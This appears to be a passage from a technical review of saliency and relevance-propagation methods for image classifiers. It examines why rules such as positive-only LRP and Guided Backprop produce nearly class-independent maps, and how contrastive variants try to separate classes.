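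The result on DenseNet-201 depends on the layer. All five methods passed in the main experiment, which used the last convolution, but all except Score-CAM failed when Williamson and colleagues used the normalisation layer just before the classifier. They attribute the difference to sparse activity, because fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class in the convolution, compared with about 1,000 in the normalisation layer. But the last convolution has only 32 channels, while the classifier receives 1,920, most of them from earlier layers. The maps that passed therefore explain a small part of what determines the logit, and the failures at the normalisation layer seem more relevant to the prediction.

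Maps can fail this test without being identical, since an overlap of 60 percent in every image would give a p-value close to 1. They can also pass with an overlap of 45 percent in every image, although unrelated maps would overlap by only about 5 percent. Reporting the median overlap would be more informative than reporting the p-value.

A method may even pass by accident. Williamson and colleagues remark that Score-CAM's masked images on ResNet often looked identical for the two classes or showed nothing, yet Score-CAM passed on ResNet. A blank map has no meaningful top 5 percent, so the program has to pick pixels arbitrarily, and they may not overlap with the pixels picked for the other class. Blank maps could explain the pass, though the paper does not check this.

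The larger difficulty is that two classes can share evidence. The two most probable classes for a photograph of a bird may well be similar species, and the network may use the same head and wings as evidence for both. Williamson and colleagues argue that the maps overlap even for very different classes, but their p-values pool similar and dissimilar pairs. They also tested only this one family of methods. They discuss a contrastive form of LRP but did not run it, and they did not test ordinary LRP or gradient times input, so the results are not direct evidence about either.

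### Why Grad-CAM passes some tests and fails others

Grad-CAM separated the cat from the dog and performed best overall on generated patches, but failed on three of four networks. These findings are compatible because the studies tested it on different tasks.

In the cat-and-dog photograph and the two-feature scenario, the evidence for the two classes lies in different places, where different channels are active, so changing the channels' weights moves the map. An ordinary ImageNet photograph, however, usually has one main object. In the example with two channels, suppose that a third class, "lynx", has the weights 0.8 and −0.4. Its map is (3.2, 0), which highlights the same position as the cat map. If the lynx logit depends on the cat's fur, the map is correct, but the test of Williamson and colleagues would still count it as a failure.

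The single-feature scenario also has one object, and Grad-CAM did best of all there. But the optimisation had made that patch irrelevant to the second class, whereas a cat's fur is very likely relevant to the class "lynx".

Grad-CAM's low resolution increases the overlap further. For an image of standard size, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so 5 percent of the image covers only two or three cells. If the same cell has the highest value for both classes, the top pixels will mostly coincide. Grad-CAM cannot show that one species has a darker beak if the whole head fits into one cell, even when the network relies on the beak.

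So Grad-CAM at the last layer depends on the class, but it often can't show what distinguishes two similar classes in the same object. It is unknown how much of the overlap comes from shared evidence and how much from lost detail, because nobody measured the evidence for the second class in these photographs.

### How LRP rules compare on one network

Gibaru and Nyiri compared LRP rules on 50 photographs. For each photograph, they explained VGG-16's two most probable classes and computed the rank correlation between the absolute values of the two relevance maps. A correlation of 1 means that the pixels have the same order for both classes.

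The correlation was 0.76 for the basic rule and 1.00, to two decimals, for every other rule compared: the positive-only rule, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, its variant with weights set by activity, and both versions of Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. The positive-only result agrees with what Deng and colleagues saw in individual maps from deep Taylor decomposition on VGG-19.

Shared evidence is a poor explanation for a value of 1.00, because the basic rule's ranking did change for the same pairs of classes in the same network. Absolute values cannot be the reason either, at least for the positive-only rule, because its maps contain no negative relevance here and so lose nothing when the signs are dropped. The gap between two classes could be as small as the other rules indicate only if the network ranked some 50,000 pixels in almost the same order for both.

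The basic rule's correlation of 0.76 is harder to judge. On VGG-16 the rule is equivalent to gradient times input, so the common factor $|x_i|$ raises the correlation, while noise in the gradient probably lowers it. The experiment does not show that 0.76 reflects the right amount of change, because the true evidence for each class is unknown.

Ranking the rules by class dependence almost reverses their ranking by removal score. The positive-only and alpha-beta rules had the highest removal scores on VGG-16, and the basic rule barely beat a random ranking. A user who chose a rule by its removal score would have got practically the same pixel ranking for the predicted class and the runner-up. That ranking can still identify pixels that matter to the prediction, but it can't show why the network preferred one class to the other.

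Gibaru and Nyiri attribute the high correlations to the fact that, for these rules, the class enters only through the output layer. This does not quite fit Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which adjusts its proportions throughout the network to the output being explained. For the LRP rules, the explanation is true but incomplete, because the class also enters only through the output layer under the basic rule. Under each LRP rule, the division of the logit among the last hidden units depends on the target class, but below that layer each unit splits its relevance in the same proportions for every class. Where the maps for different classes are nearly the same, splitting relevance in these proportions must therefore remove the difference between them. Sixt and colleagues had already proved this for rules whose proportions are never negative.

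## Why do some rules give nearly the same map for every class?

In the small network with two inputs and two hidden units, a single step of the positive-only rule makes the maps for classes A and B more alike. At the input (1, 1), logit B is −h₁ + 2h₂ = −1 + 4 = 3. Under the basic rule, h₁ receives −1 and h₂ receives 4. h₁ passes −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, while h₂ passes 2 to each, so the inputs receive 0 and 3. Under the positive-only rule, h₁ receives nothing because it lowered the logit, and h₂ receives all 3 and passes 1.5 to each input.

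Cosine similarity measures how close two lists of relevances are to being proportional:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Rule | Class A: x₁, x₂ | Class B: x₁, x₂ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5, −1 | 0, 3 | −0.20 |
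| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 4.33, −0.33 | 0.63, 2.38 | 0.18 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.67, 0.33 | 1.14, 1.86 | 0.60 |
| Positive-only | 3, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.89 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 12, 0 | 0, 9 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score | 3, −1 | 1, 3 | 0 |

At the hidden layer, the positive-only rule gives (2, 2) for A and (0, 3) for B, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Going from the hidden layer to the inputs raises the similarity to 0.89. Under the basic rule, the same step lowers it from 0.51 to −0.20.

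Under the positive-only rule, h₁ passes all its relevance to x₁ and h₂ splits its relevance equally between x₁ and x₂, whatever the class. Every map is therefore a mixture of the patterns (1, 0) and (½, ½). No mixture with non-negative amounts gives x₂ more than x₁, so x₂ cannot be the top feature for any class with a positive logit. Yet removing x₂ lowers logit B three times as much as removing x₁. If additional lower layers divided relevance in the same proportions, the cosine would rise to 0.98 after one layer and 0.997 after two.

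### Why the maps converge

Each step of a propagation rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix. Column $k$ of the matrix holds the fractions that upper unit $k$ sends to the lower units. For the positive-only rule in the small network, it is

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Passing relevance through several layers multiplies their matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove what happens to such a product when no entry is negative. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ be non-negative matrices of bounded size that approach a limit. If the limit has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns, then

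$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{\top}$$

The right-hand side is a rank-one matrix, so all its columns are multiples of the single list $c$. Hajnal and Friedland had proved similar results for square matrices.

In a network, a zero column belongs to a unit that passes no relevance down. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if their units pass relevance to entirely different lower units. The theorem therefore requires every pair of units to share at least one recipient, which is easy to satisfy in a fully connected layer.

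The proof uses the angles between the columns. The columns of the first matrix, as vectors, span a cone. Each column of the next product is a non-negative combination of those vectors, so it lies inside the cone, and the largest angle between two columns cannot grow. The cosine of that angle therefore never falls, and because it cannot exceed 1, it converges. If the limit were below 1, further matrices would, except in the excluded cases, keep multiplying the cosine by a factor that stays clearly above 1, and it would eventually exceed 1. The angle must therefore shrink to zero.

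Now let $v$ be the relevances at the top of such a chain, which depend on the target class. The map is

$$c\,\gamma^{\top} v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\,c$$

and $\gamma^{\top}v$ is a single number. The class can change this number but not the pattern $c$. If the rule conserves relevance and $c$ adds up to 1, the number is the logit itself, so a class with a negative logit gets the same map with every sign reversed. In a typical classifier, only the last layer distinguishes the classes, and at full convergence all it can do is rescale the map.

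The pattern $c$ still depends on the image and on the lower layers' weights, so it can mark pixels that matter to many classes. This may be why the positive-only rule did well in removal tests while ranking the pixels in almost the same order for the two most probable classes.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each convolution as if it covered a single position. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. After seven matrices, the product's columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

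Gu, Yang and Tresp observed this problem before the theorem was proved. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), they applied the positive-only rule above the first layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical to one another and to a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. They attributed this to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which record which units were active and which won a max-pooling step. These masks and switches are the same for every class, and they determine which pixels can receive any relevance.

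Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the small network supports their view. Both hidden units are active for every class, so the masks are identical, but the basic rule produces very different maps for different classes. The masks limit where relevance can go but don't determine how much each pixel gets.

### What negative relevance changes

The basic rule's matrices contain negative entries, so its maps can leave the cone. For class B, h₁ receives −1 and subtracts its pattern (2, −1) from the map. Gradient times input behaves the same way because the two methods are equivalent on ReLU networks without biases.

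In DeepLIFT, evidence can cross between the positive and negative streams at every layer. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange to test whether it keeps the maps for different classes distinct. Each stream then passed through its own chain of matrices, and the maps converged, as the theorem predicts. This test isolates the effect of the exchange better than a comparison of DeepLIFT with LRP, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differed only in the exchange.

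Even with negative entries, the maps for different classes can become nearly the same. If further layers repeated the basic rule's proportions from the small network, the cosine between the maps for A and B would rise from −0.20 to 0.26 and then to 0.90, because the pattern (1, −1) would grow by half at each layer and eventually dominate both maps. Different layers of a trained network have different weights, so their dominant patterns need not line up like this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

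This can happen in practice with PatternNet, which propagates using an estimate of the signal each unit detects in place of the unit's weights. Its matrices can have entries of either sign, but the estimates within a layer tend to point in the direction in which the layer's input varies most. In almost every layer of VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest. Such a matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, so the chain converges.

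The alpha-beta rule also has negative entries, and in the small network its maps for A and B are perpendicular. But Sixt and colleagues simulated long chains that weighted positive and negative entries separately, and these still converged as long as the negative weight was below about 4. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 is well within that range.

### Testing the prediction on trained networks

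In 2020, Sixt and colleagues tested these predictions on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 200 validation images per network. In one experiment, they explained two logits for each image, the true class's and a randomly chosen one, and compared the two maps by structural similarity (SSIM). The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

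For one photograph, the positive-only rule on VGG-16 produced a map for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the reported difference between them was only 0.00037.

The scores of 0.4 to 0.8 do not show that the other methods changed their maps correctly, because noise also lowers SSIM. A score near 1 is easier to interpret, because nearly identical maps could be correct only if the network had used practically the same evidence for the true class and for one of the other 999 classes in image after image.

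In their other experiment, they replaced the class signal with random relevances at an upper layer, propagated these down, and did the same with a second random set. The cosine similarity between the two results shows how much the starting values still matter. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths per network. In convolutional layers, they compared the channels at each position separately and reported the median.

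The basic rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. All the other methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99, and the positive-only rule was among the fastest to converge. Even in the small network, its median cosine was within a millionth of 1. The last step to the pixels overstates the effect somewhat, because a pixel has only three colour channels and short vectors align more easily, but the cosines were already high in the layers above.

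Giving negative contributions more weight, with α = 5 and β = 4, weakened the convergence on VGG-16, though the maps were noisier. On ResNet-50, the rule still converged considerably.

Some similarity between classes is legitimate, because no class should give much relevance to a region that the lower layers ignore. Binder and colleagues computed a relevance map for the sum of the activations at layer 12 of VGG-16, which does not depend on a class, and found that the map resembled the one for the true class. But ignored regions do not explain why the pixels that the network does use should keep the same relative importance for every class.

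Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long because standard image collections mostly show one object per picture, and because people could blame the network for an odd map. They add that the problem might do little harm in some applications. For example, a map that marks signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may need only local, low-level features, and the scan contains no competing object.

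Similar maps may have causes other than convergence, since the Grad-CAM maps that Williamson and colleagues compared did not come from such a chain of matrices.

### Composite rules

Before anyone had identified the convergence, researchers recommended the rules most prone to it. Montavon and colleagues reported that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, but that the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. The maps also have more layers over which to converge in a deeper network.

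Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues argue for using different rules at different depths in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). They found that the alpha-beta rule, when applied throughout the network, tends to mark the same strongly activating features whichever class is being explained. Their composite uses the basic rule or a small ε in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions, sometimes with the flat rule at the bottom of the network.

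In a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the highlighted area in the composite map moved from one animal to the other when the target class changed. The maps from the positive-only rule, the basic rule and Guided Backprop highlighted much the same areas for both classes. Maps that used the alpha-beta rule in the upper layers did not show where the object was.

They also measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box around the labelled object. To check that the networks relied mainly on the object, they first covered either the box or everything outside it, and found that covering the box lowered the logit more. The table gives the average share for CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs and for VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

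| Rule | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 0.532 | 0.714 |
| Basic | 0.480 | 0.632 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.470 | 0.710 |
| Positive-only | 0.403 | 0.699 |
| Equal relevance for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.547 |

Pascal VOC photographs often show several kinds of object, and the test computes a map for each class present. A map that stays the same for every class cannot fit the different boxes, and the positive-only rule has the worst score in the Pascal VOC column. The ImageNet boxes mark only one class per photograph, so a map that highlights the main object does well even if it is the same for every class. In the ImageNet column, the positive-only rule narrowly beats the composite with the same α.

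This pattern suggests that much of the composite's advantage comes from class sensitivity, although the two networks also differ in depth. The composite had the advantage on both data sets under a version of the score that gives more weight to small objects.

Sixt and colleagues accept that composite maps change with the class, but object that the fine detail does not. In VGG-16, random relevance vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align where the alpha-beta rule was first applied. The upper layers could therefore determine how much relevance each region received, but the converging layers below had largely fixed which details stood out within it. A composite map can move from a cat to a dog when the class changes, but it may highlight the same details for two similar species.

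The regions can still change because convolutions pass relevance only to nearby positions. A 1 by 1 convolution passes relevance only to the same position, so units at different positions share no recipients, which is the excluded case of orthogonal columns. The channels therefore converge at each position, but the positions stay independent. With 3 by 3 convolutions, neighbouring units share recipients, and the convergence spreads slowly across the image.

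The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so three 3 by 3 convolutions are enough for relevance from opposite corners to reach the same position. ResNet-50 also has only one fully connected layer, and the average-pooling layer below it sends the same class signal back to every position. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent global convergence on this network.

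Skip connections also slow the convergence, because they pass a unit's relevance directly to its counterpart below. Suppose that in the small network they carried half of each hidden unit's relevance, from h₁ to x₁ and from h₂ to x₂. The positive-only rule would then raise the cosine from 0.71 to 0.76 instead of 0.89. Binder and colleagues found that in ResNet-34, the skip connection around one layer contributed more to the map than the layer itself. In ResNet-50, however, the converging rules still gave nearly the same map for every class despite the skip connections.

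### Guided Backprop partly rebuilds the image

Guided Backprop also gives nearly the same map for every class, but the theorem about matrix products does not cover it. Guided Backprop discards negative derivatives, so its backward pass is not a fixed chain of matrices. In the small network, it gives 5 and −1 for class A, the same as the gradient. For class B, it drops h₁'s negative derivative and gives 2 and 2, while the gradient gives 0 and 3.

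*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Each filter $w$ is a list of weights applied to a small patch $y$ of the image, and is active if $w\cdot y$ is positive. The gradient is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the class logit. These logit weights are positive and negative equally often, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise.

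Guided Backprop keeps only the filters with positive weights, so they add up instead. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the filter weights, the average of $w$, counting inactive filters as zero, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot \mathbf{1}(w\cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The active filters cancel in directions perpendicular to the patch, leaving only the patch. Adding up all the patches approximately rebuilds the image. The result doesn't depend on the class because the positive weights have the same average for every class.

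Small filters make this work because the average settles quickly when a patch has few pixels. In an experiment on random networks, a convolutional layer with 64 filters produced a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units, even though the fully connected layer worked on a smaller image.

In a trained network, the rebuilding is only partial. The first filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later layers remove more. Nie and colleagues argue that the remaining picture is the same for every class because all units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 have nearly the same modified gradient. Their evidence for the similarity of these gradients is that two randomly chosen units had similar weight histograms. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated lists of weights can have the same histogram.

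Their direct measurements are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two random logits. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backprop, with both trained and random weights. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backprop map stayed almost the same.

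Sixt and colleagues confirmed that one earlier result came from a bug in the code that Adebayo's team used for Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM. The bug kept the maps identical even after the team randomised the early layers. With the bug fixed, Guided Backprop still largely ignored the later layers, so the main criticism stands.

### What this implies for transformers

The theorem also applies to transformers if a rule uses only non-negative fractions. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) describes such a rule, which propagates relevance only along non-negative contributions. Attention makes shared recipients likely, because softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so two output tokens usually draw on some of the same tokens below. Skip connections have the opposite effect. The theorem doesn't quantify how quickly the maps converge in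 a trained transformer, which depends on the balance between these two effects.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP do not necessarily have this problem, because they can keep signed contributions in the linear layers, but much depends on the settings. When *Playing the Network Backward* tuned the gamma rule on ViT-B/16 to place relevance inside the labelled object, it selected γ = 2. In the small network, that setting gives a cosine of 0.74 between the maps for A and B, not far from the positive-only rule's 0.89. A search that rewards only localisation of the labelled object can therefore move towards a less class-sensitive rule with no sign of this in the score.

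Some evidence suggests that relevance propagation can distinguish objects in a vision transformer. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes a method by Chefer and colleagues, based on deep Taylor decomposition. In images with two animals, it highlights the animal of the target class, while attention rollout and Grad-CAM highlight both. The method also multiplies relevances by gradients of the class score at the attention blocks, which may restore class information that positive-only propagation would lose. But the review supports the claim with example pictures, and separating two animals is the easier task, which composite rules could already do.

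The random-logit and random-vector tests of 2020 covered only convolutional networks, and comparable results for CP-LRP and AttnLRP seem to be missing. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and vision transformers, using 1,000 images, but it does not fill this gap because it explained only the predicted class. Its five metrics cover faithfulness, localisation, robustness and complexity, and a method could do well on all of them while giving the same map for every class.

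## How can attribution show what separates one class from another?

A map can change correctly with the class and still not show why the classifier preferred that class to another. In the linear classifier, the three features contribute 6, 1 and 0 to the cat logit and 6, −1 and 1 to the dog logit. Feature 1 comes first in both rankings, but it cannot be the reason that cat beat dog, because it adds 6 to each. Subtracting the contributions removes it:

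$$(6,\,1,\,0) - (6,\,-1,\,1) = (0,\,2,\,-1)$$

The differences add up to 1, which is cat's lead over dog. Feature 2 adds 2 to that lead, and feature 3 subtracts 1. This is a contrastive attribution, and the class used for comparison, here dog, is called the foil.

### Which score to explain

With only two classes, softmax depends on nothing but the difference between the logits, as Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, point out:

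$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

With more classes, the probabilities still depend only on differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to criticize explanations of single logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the training loss. For example, adding 10x₃ to all three logits changes the cat contributions to (6, 1, 10) and the dog contributions to (6, −1, 11). Feature 3 now ranks first for both animals, although the classifier's predictions are the same and the cat contributions minus the dog contributions are still (0, 2, −1).

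Srinivas and Fleuret's conclusion that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own is too strong for trained networks. They interpret a logit as a rough measure of how typical the image is of its class. In their experiments, training that strengthened this property made gradient maps more structured and more explanatory, though one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, fell from 78.0 to 72.2 percent. This suggests that a logit can contain information about what the network has learned about the appearance of cats, even if some of that information has no effect on the choice between cat and dog. Their argument does show that removal tests can mislead if they track the logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking the probability or the accuracy instead.

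The table applies gradient times input to several scores that could each count as "the score for cat".

| Score explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat minus dog | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Cat minus car | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat minus the average of dog and car | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds of cat | 0.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Log-probability of cat | 0.00 | 0.54 | −0.27 |
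| Probability of cat | 0.00 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

The log-odds compare a class with all the others at once:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k}$$

The competing classes with the largest logits contribute most to the sum, so the row for the log-odds is practically the same as the row for cat minus dog. The last three rows are proportional to one another. Multiplying the log-odds attributions by 1 − p gives the log-probability attributions, and multiplying them by p(1 − p) gives the probability attributions.

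These factors cause saturation. With cat's current lead of 1 over dog, p(1 − p) is 0.197. With a lead of 10 it would be about 0.00005, so the attributions would almost vanish when cat's probability is close to 1. The ranking within one map stays the same, since every feature shrinks by the same factor. But an average over many images would mostly reflect those with small leads, and rounding errors can distort the tiny attributions that remain. The log-probability saturates only when a class's probability is near 1, while the probability also saturates near 0.

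Saturation can also hide a feature almost completely. Removing feature 1 changes the logits for cat, dog and car from 7, 6 and −2 to 1, 0 and 0, and the probability of cat falls from 0.73 to 0.58. Feature 1 doesn't separate cat from dog, but it keeps the logit for car far below the other two. The gradient misses this because the logit for car is so low that a small change in it barely affects the probability of cat.

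Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour explaining the probability, because two networks with the same outputs can have very different logit gradients. The exception is methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. They also tried the log-probability and rarely saw a noticeable difference from the probability. With Grad-CAM they could not have seen one, because the two maps differ only by a constant factor.

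A logit difference or the log-odds avoids both problems, so there is little reason to apply gradient times input to the probability. The logit difference is better for comparing two named classes, and the log-odds for comparing one class with all the rest. The probability is the better choice for measuring the effect of removing a feature, as in the example with car. A single logit is still useful for finding everything that supports a class, including evidence it shares with other classes. In a classifier with a separate sigmoid for each label, each logit is already the log-odds of that label, so there is no need to subtract another logit.

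### The order of subtraction and propagation

In a deep network, one can compute an attribution map for each of two classes and subtract one from the other, or add an output unit that computes the logit difference and attribute that unit's output to the input features. The two methods give the same result for gradient times input, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, but their results can differ for other rules.

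In the small network with two inputs, A − B is a unit with weights 3 and −1:

$$z_A - z_B = (2h_1 + h_2) - (-h_1 + 2h_2) = 3h_1 - h_2$$

At the input (1, 1), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 2, so the difference is 3 − 2 = 1. The positive-only rule leaves out h₂ because h₂ lowers the difference, and it assigns the full difference to x₁ through h₁, which gives the map (1, 0). Subtracting the separate positive-only maps, (3, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), gives (1.5, −0.5) instead.

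| Calculation for A − B | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, either order | 5 | −4 |
| Positive-only rule, subtracting the maps | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Positive-only rule, one unit for A − B | 1 | 0 |
| Basic rule at the top, positive-only below, either order | 2 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out score | 2 | −4 |

All the attributions add up to 1, but they differ on x₂, the input with the largest effect. Removing x₂ raises A's lead over B from 1 to 5. Only the basic rule reflects this effect correctly, and the positive-only rule with a difference unit gives x₂ no relevance.

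The order of subtraction and propagation matters only in the top layer. Below it, each LRP rule divides relevance in proportions that do not depend on how much relevance arrives, so propagating two signals and then subtracting them gives the same result as subtracting first and propagating the difference. Contrastive versions of LRP, which differ in what they subtract, therefore need only one backward pass, starting with positive relevance for the target class and negative relevance for whatever it is compared with.

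### Comparing a class with its own negation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, compare each class with a virtual opposite. The unit for "elephant" gets a twin for "non-elephant", whose incoming weights have the opposite signs. Subtracting the twin's map from the original cancels what they have in common:

$$C - \bar C = P_0\,(P_1 - \bar P_1)\,P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

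Here $P_0$ selects the class, $P_1$ holds the proportions in which the last layer passes relevance down, and $\bar P_1$ holds the corresponding proportions for the twins. The other matrices belong to the layers below and are the same for both. Negative values in the final map are set to zero.

Class B of the small network has weights −1 on h₁ and 2 on h₂. The positive-only rule sends all of B's relevance to h₂ and all of the twin's to h₁, because the twin's weights are 1 and −2. If each starts with a relevance of 1, subtracting the twin's relevance from B's gives −1 at h₁ and 1 at h₂, which becomes −0.5 at x₁ and 0.5 at x₂. Setting negative values to zero leaves only x₂. This improves on the ordinary positive-only map, which gave both inputs the same relevance although B depends mainly on x₂.

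Both weights for class A are positive, so the twin has no relevance to pass on and the map does not change. The method makes maps more specific to a class, but because neither map uses the other class's weights, it can't show why the network chose A rather than B.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with a pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies on an object of the target class. They used photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO, which often show several kinds of object. In the difficult subsets, the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image, which also contains at least one other kind of object. The table gives the percentage of hits for GoogLeNet.

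| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Size of the gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The gain is largest where the map could highlight another object instead, as one would hope from a contrastive method. The gain also depends on dividing each unit's relevance into shares that add up to one. Without this step, the hit rate on the difficult VOC images fell from 72.3 to 41.6 percent. Normalising only the two finished maps before subtracting them raised it to 58.1 percent, still below the ordinary version.

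The contrastive maps were worse than the ordinary ones at outlining an object. When Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions in ImageNet photographs, 57.0 percent of the boxes from the contrastive maps missed the required overlap with the labelled box, compared with 38.7 percent for the ordinary method. The contrastive maps usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of the object.

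### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues brought this idea to LRP in 2018. Their contrastive LRP subtracts a second map and keeps only the positive part:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

One version computes the second map from negated weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. The other computes it from the remaining classes, each of which receives an equal share of the target's score with a minus sign. For a target class $t$ among $N$ classes, the starting relevances are

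$$R_t = z_t, \qquad R_k = -\frac{z_t}{N-1}\quad\text{for } k \neq t$$

The second version explains A in the small network by starting with 4 at A and −4 at B. The positive-only rule passes 2 and −2 to the hidden units, then 1 and −1 to the inputs, and the final map is (1, 0).

In photographs with both zebras and elephants, contrastive LRP highlighted only the animals of the target class, while ordinary LRP highlighted both. Gu and colleagues also ran a test on 50,000 ImageNet images. They took the 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest point, replaced its pixels with average values, and measured how far the true class's score fell.

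| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain over LRP is clear on AlexNet and small on VGG-16. Guided Backprop does best on VGG-16 even though its maps hardly change with the class, so this test is a weak measure of contrast between classes. The test uses only the true class, which is usually the class of the main object.

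With 1,000 classes, equal shares cause a problem. A strong rival receives only 1/999 of the negative relevance, the same as a class that has nothing to do with the image. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, instead start from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to each logit:

$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_k = -p_t\,p_k\quad\text{for } k \neq t$$

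The starting relevances in softmax-gradient LRP also add up to zero, but likely classes count for more. In the linear example, contrastive LRP starts with 7 for cat and −3.5 each for dog and car, while softmax-gradient LRP starts with 0.197 for cat, −0.197 for dog and −0.00007 for car. With only two classes, both methods subtract the same single class, so their maps differ only in scale.

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG-16 and added a better one, in which they explained the second most probable class. Covering the highest-ranked patch should lower that class's probability. Their method, softmax-gradient LRP, lowered it most for every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels, followed by contrastive LRP. Guided Grad-CAM did worse than both, although it had been slightly ahead of softmax-gradient LRP for the true class when patches were at least 5 pixels wide. With ordinary LRP, the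 second class's probability rose, presumably because the patch lay on the main object and covering it weakened the leading class.

The softmax-gradient method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was a minor part of it, such as chocolate sauce on a plate. Iwana and colleagues say this happened because the subtracted classes overwhelmed the target. Contrastive LRP had the same problem.

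Another problem is that the starting values are derivatives, not amounts of score, so the method compares each feature's share of the two logits instead of the points it adds to them. Under the basic rule, feature 1 supplies 6/7 of the cat logit and all of the dog logit, so its relevance is −0.03, as if it counted against cat, although it adds 6 points to both. Multiplying each starting value by its logit corrects this and gives gradient times input on the probability. Contrastive LRP also compares shares, because its positive and negative relevances have equal totals whatever the logits are.

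### What subtraction leaves unresolved

Both LRP methods normally use the positive-only rule in the hidden layers, where the maps for different classes converge to a single pattern $c$. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction increases class sensitivity without removing the cause of this convergence. If the lower layers had converged completely, every map would be $c$ multiplied by the sum of the starting relevances. That sum is zero in both methods, so the map would be blank. In a real network convergence is incomplete and leaves a small remainder, which software stretches over the full range of colours. In the small network, 4 and −4 at the outputs became 1 and −1 at the inputs, and every further layer with the same proportions would halve them again.

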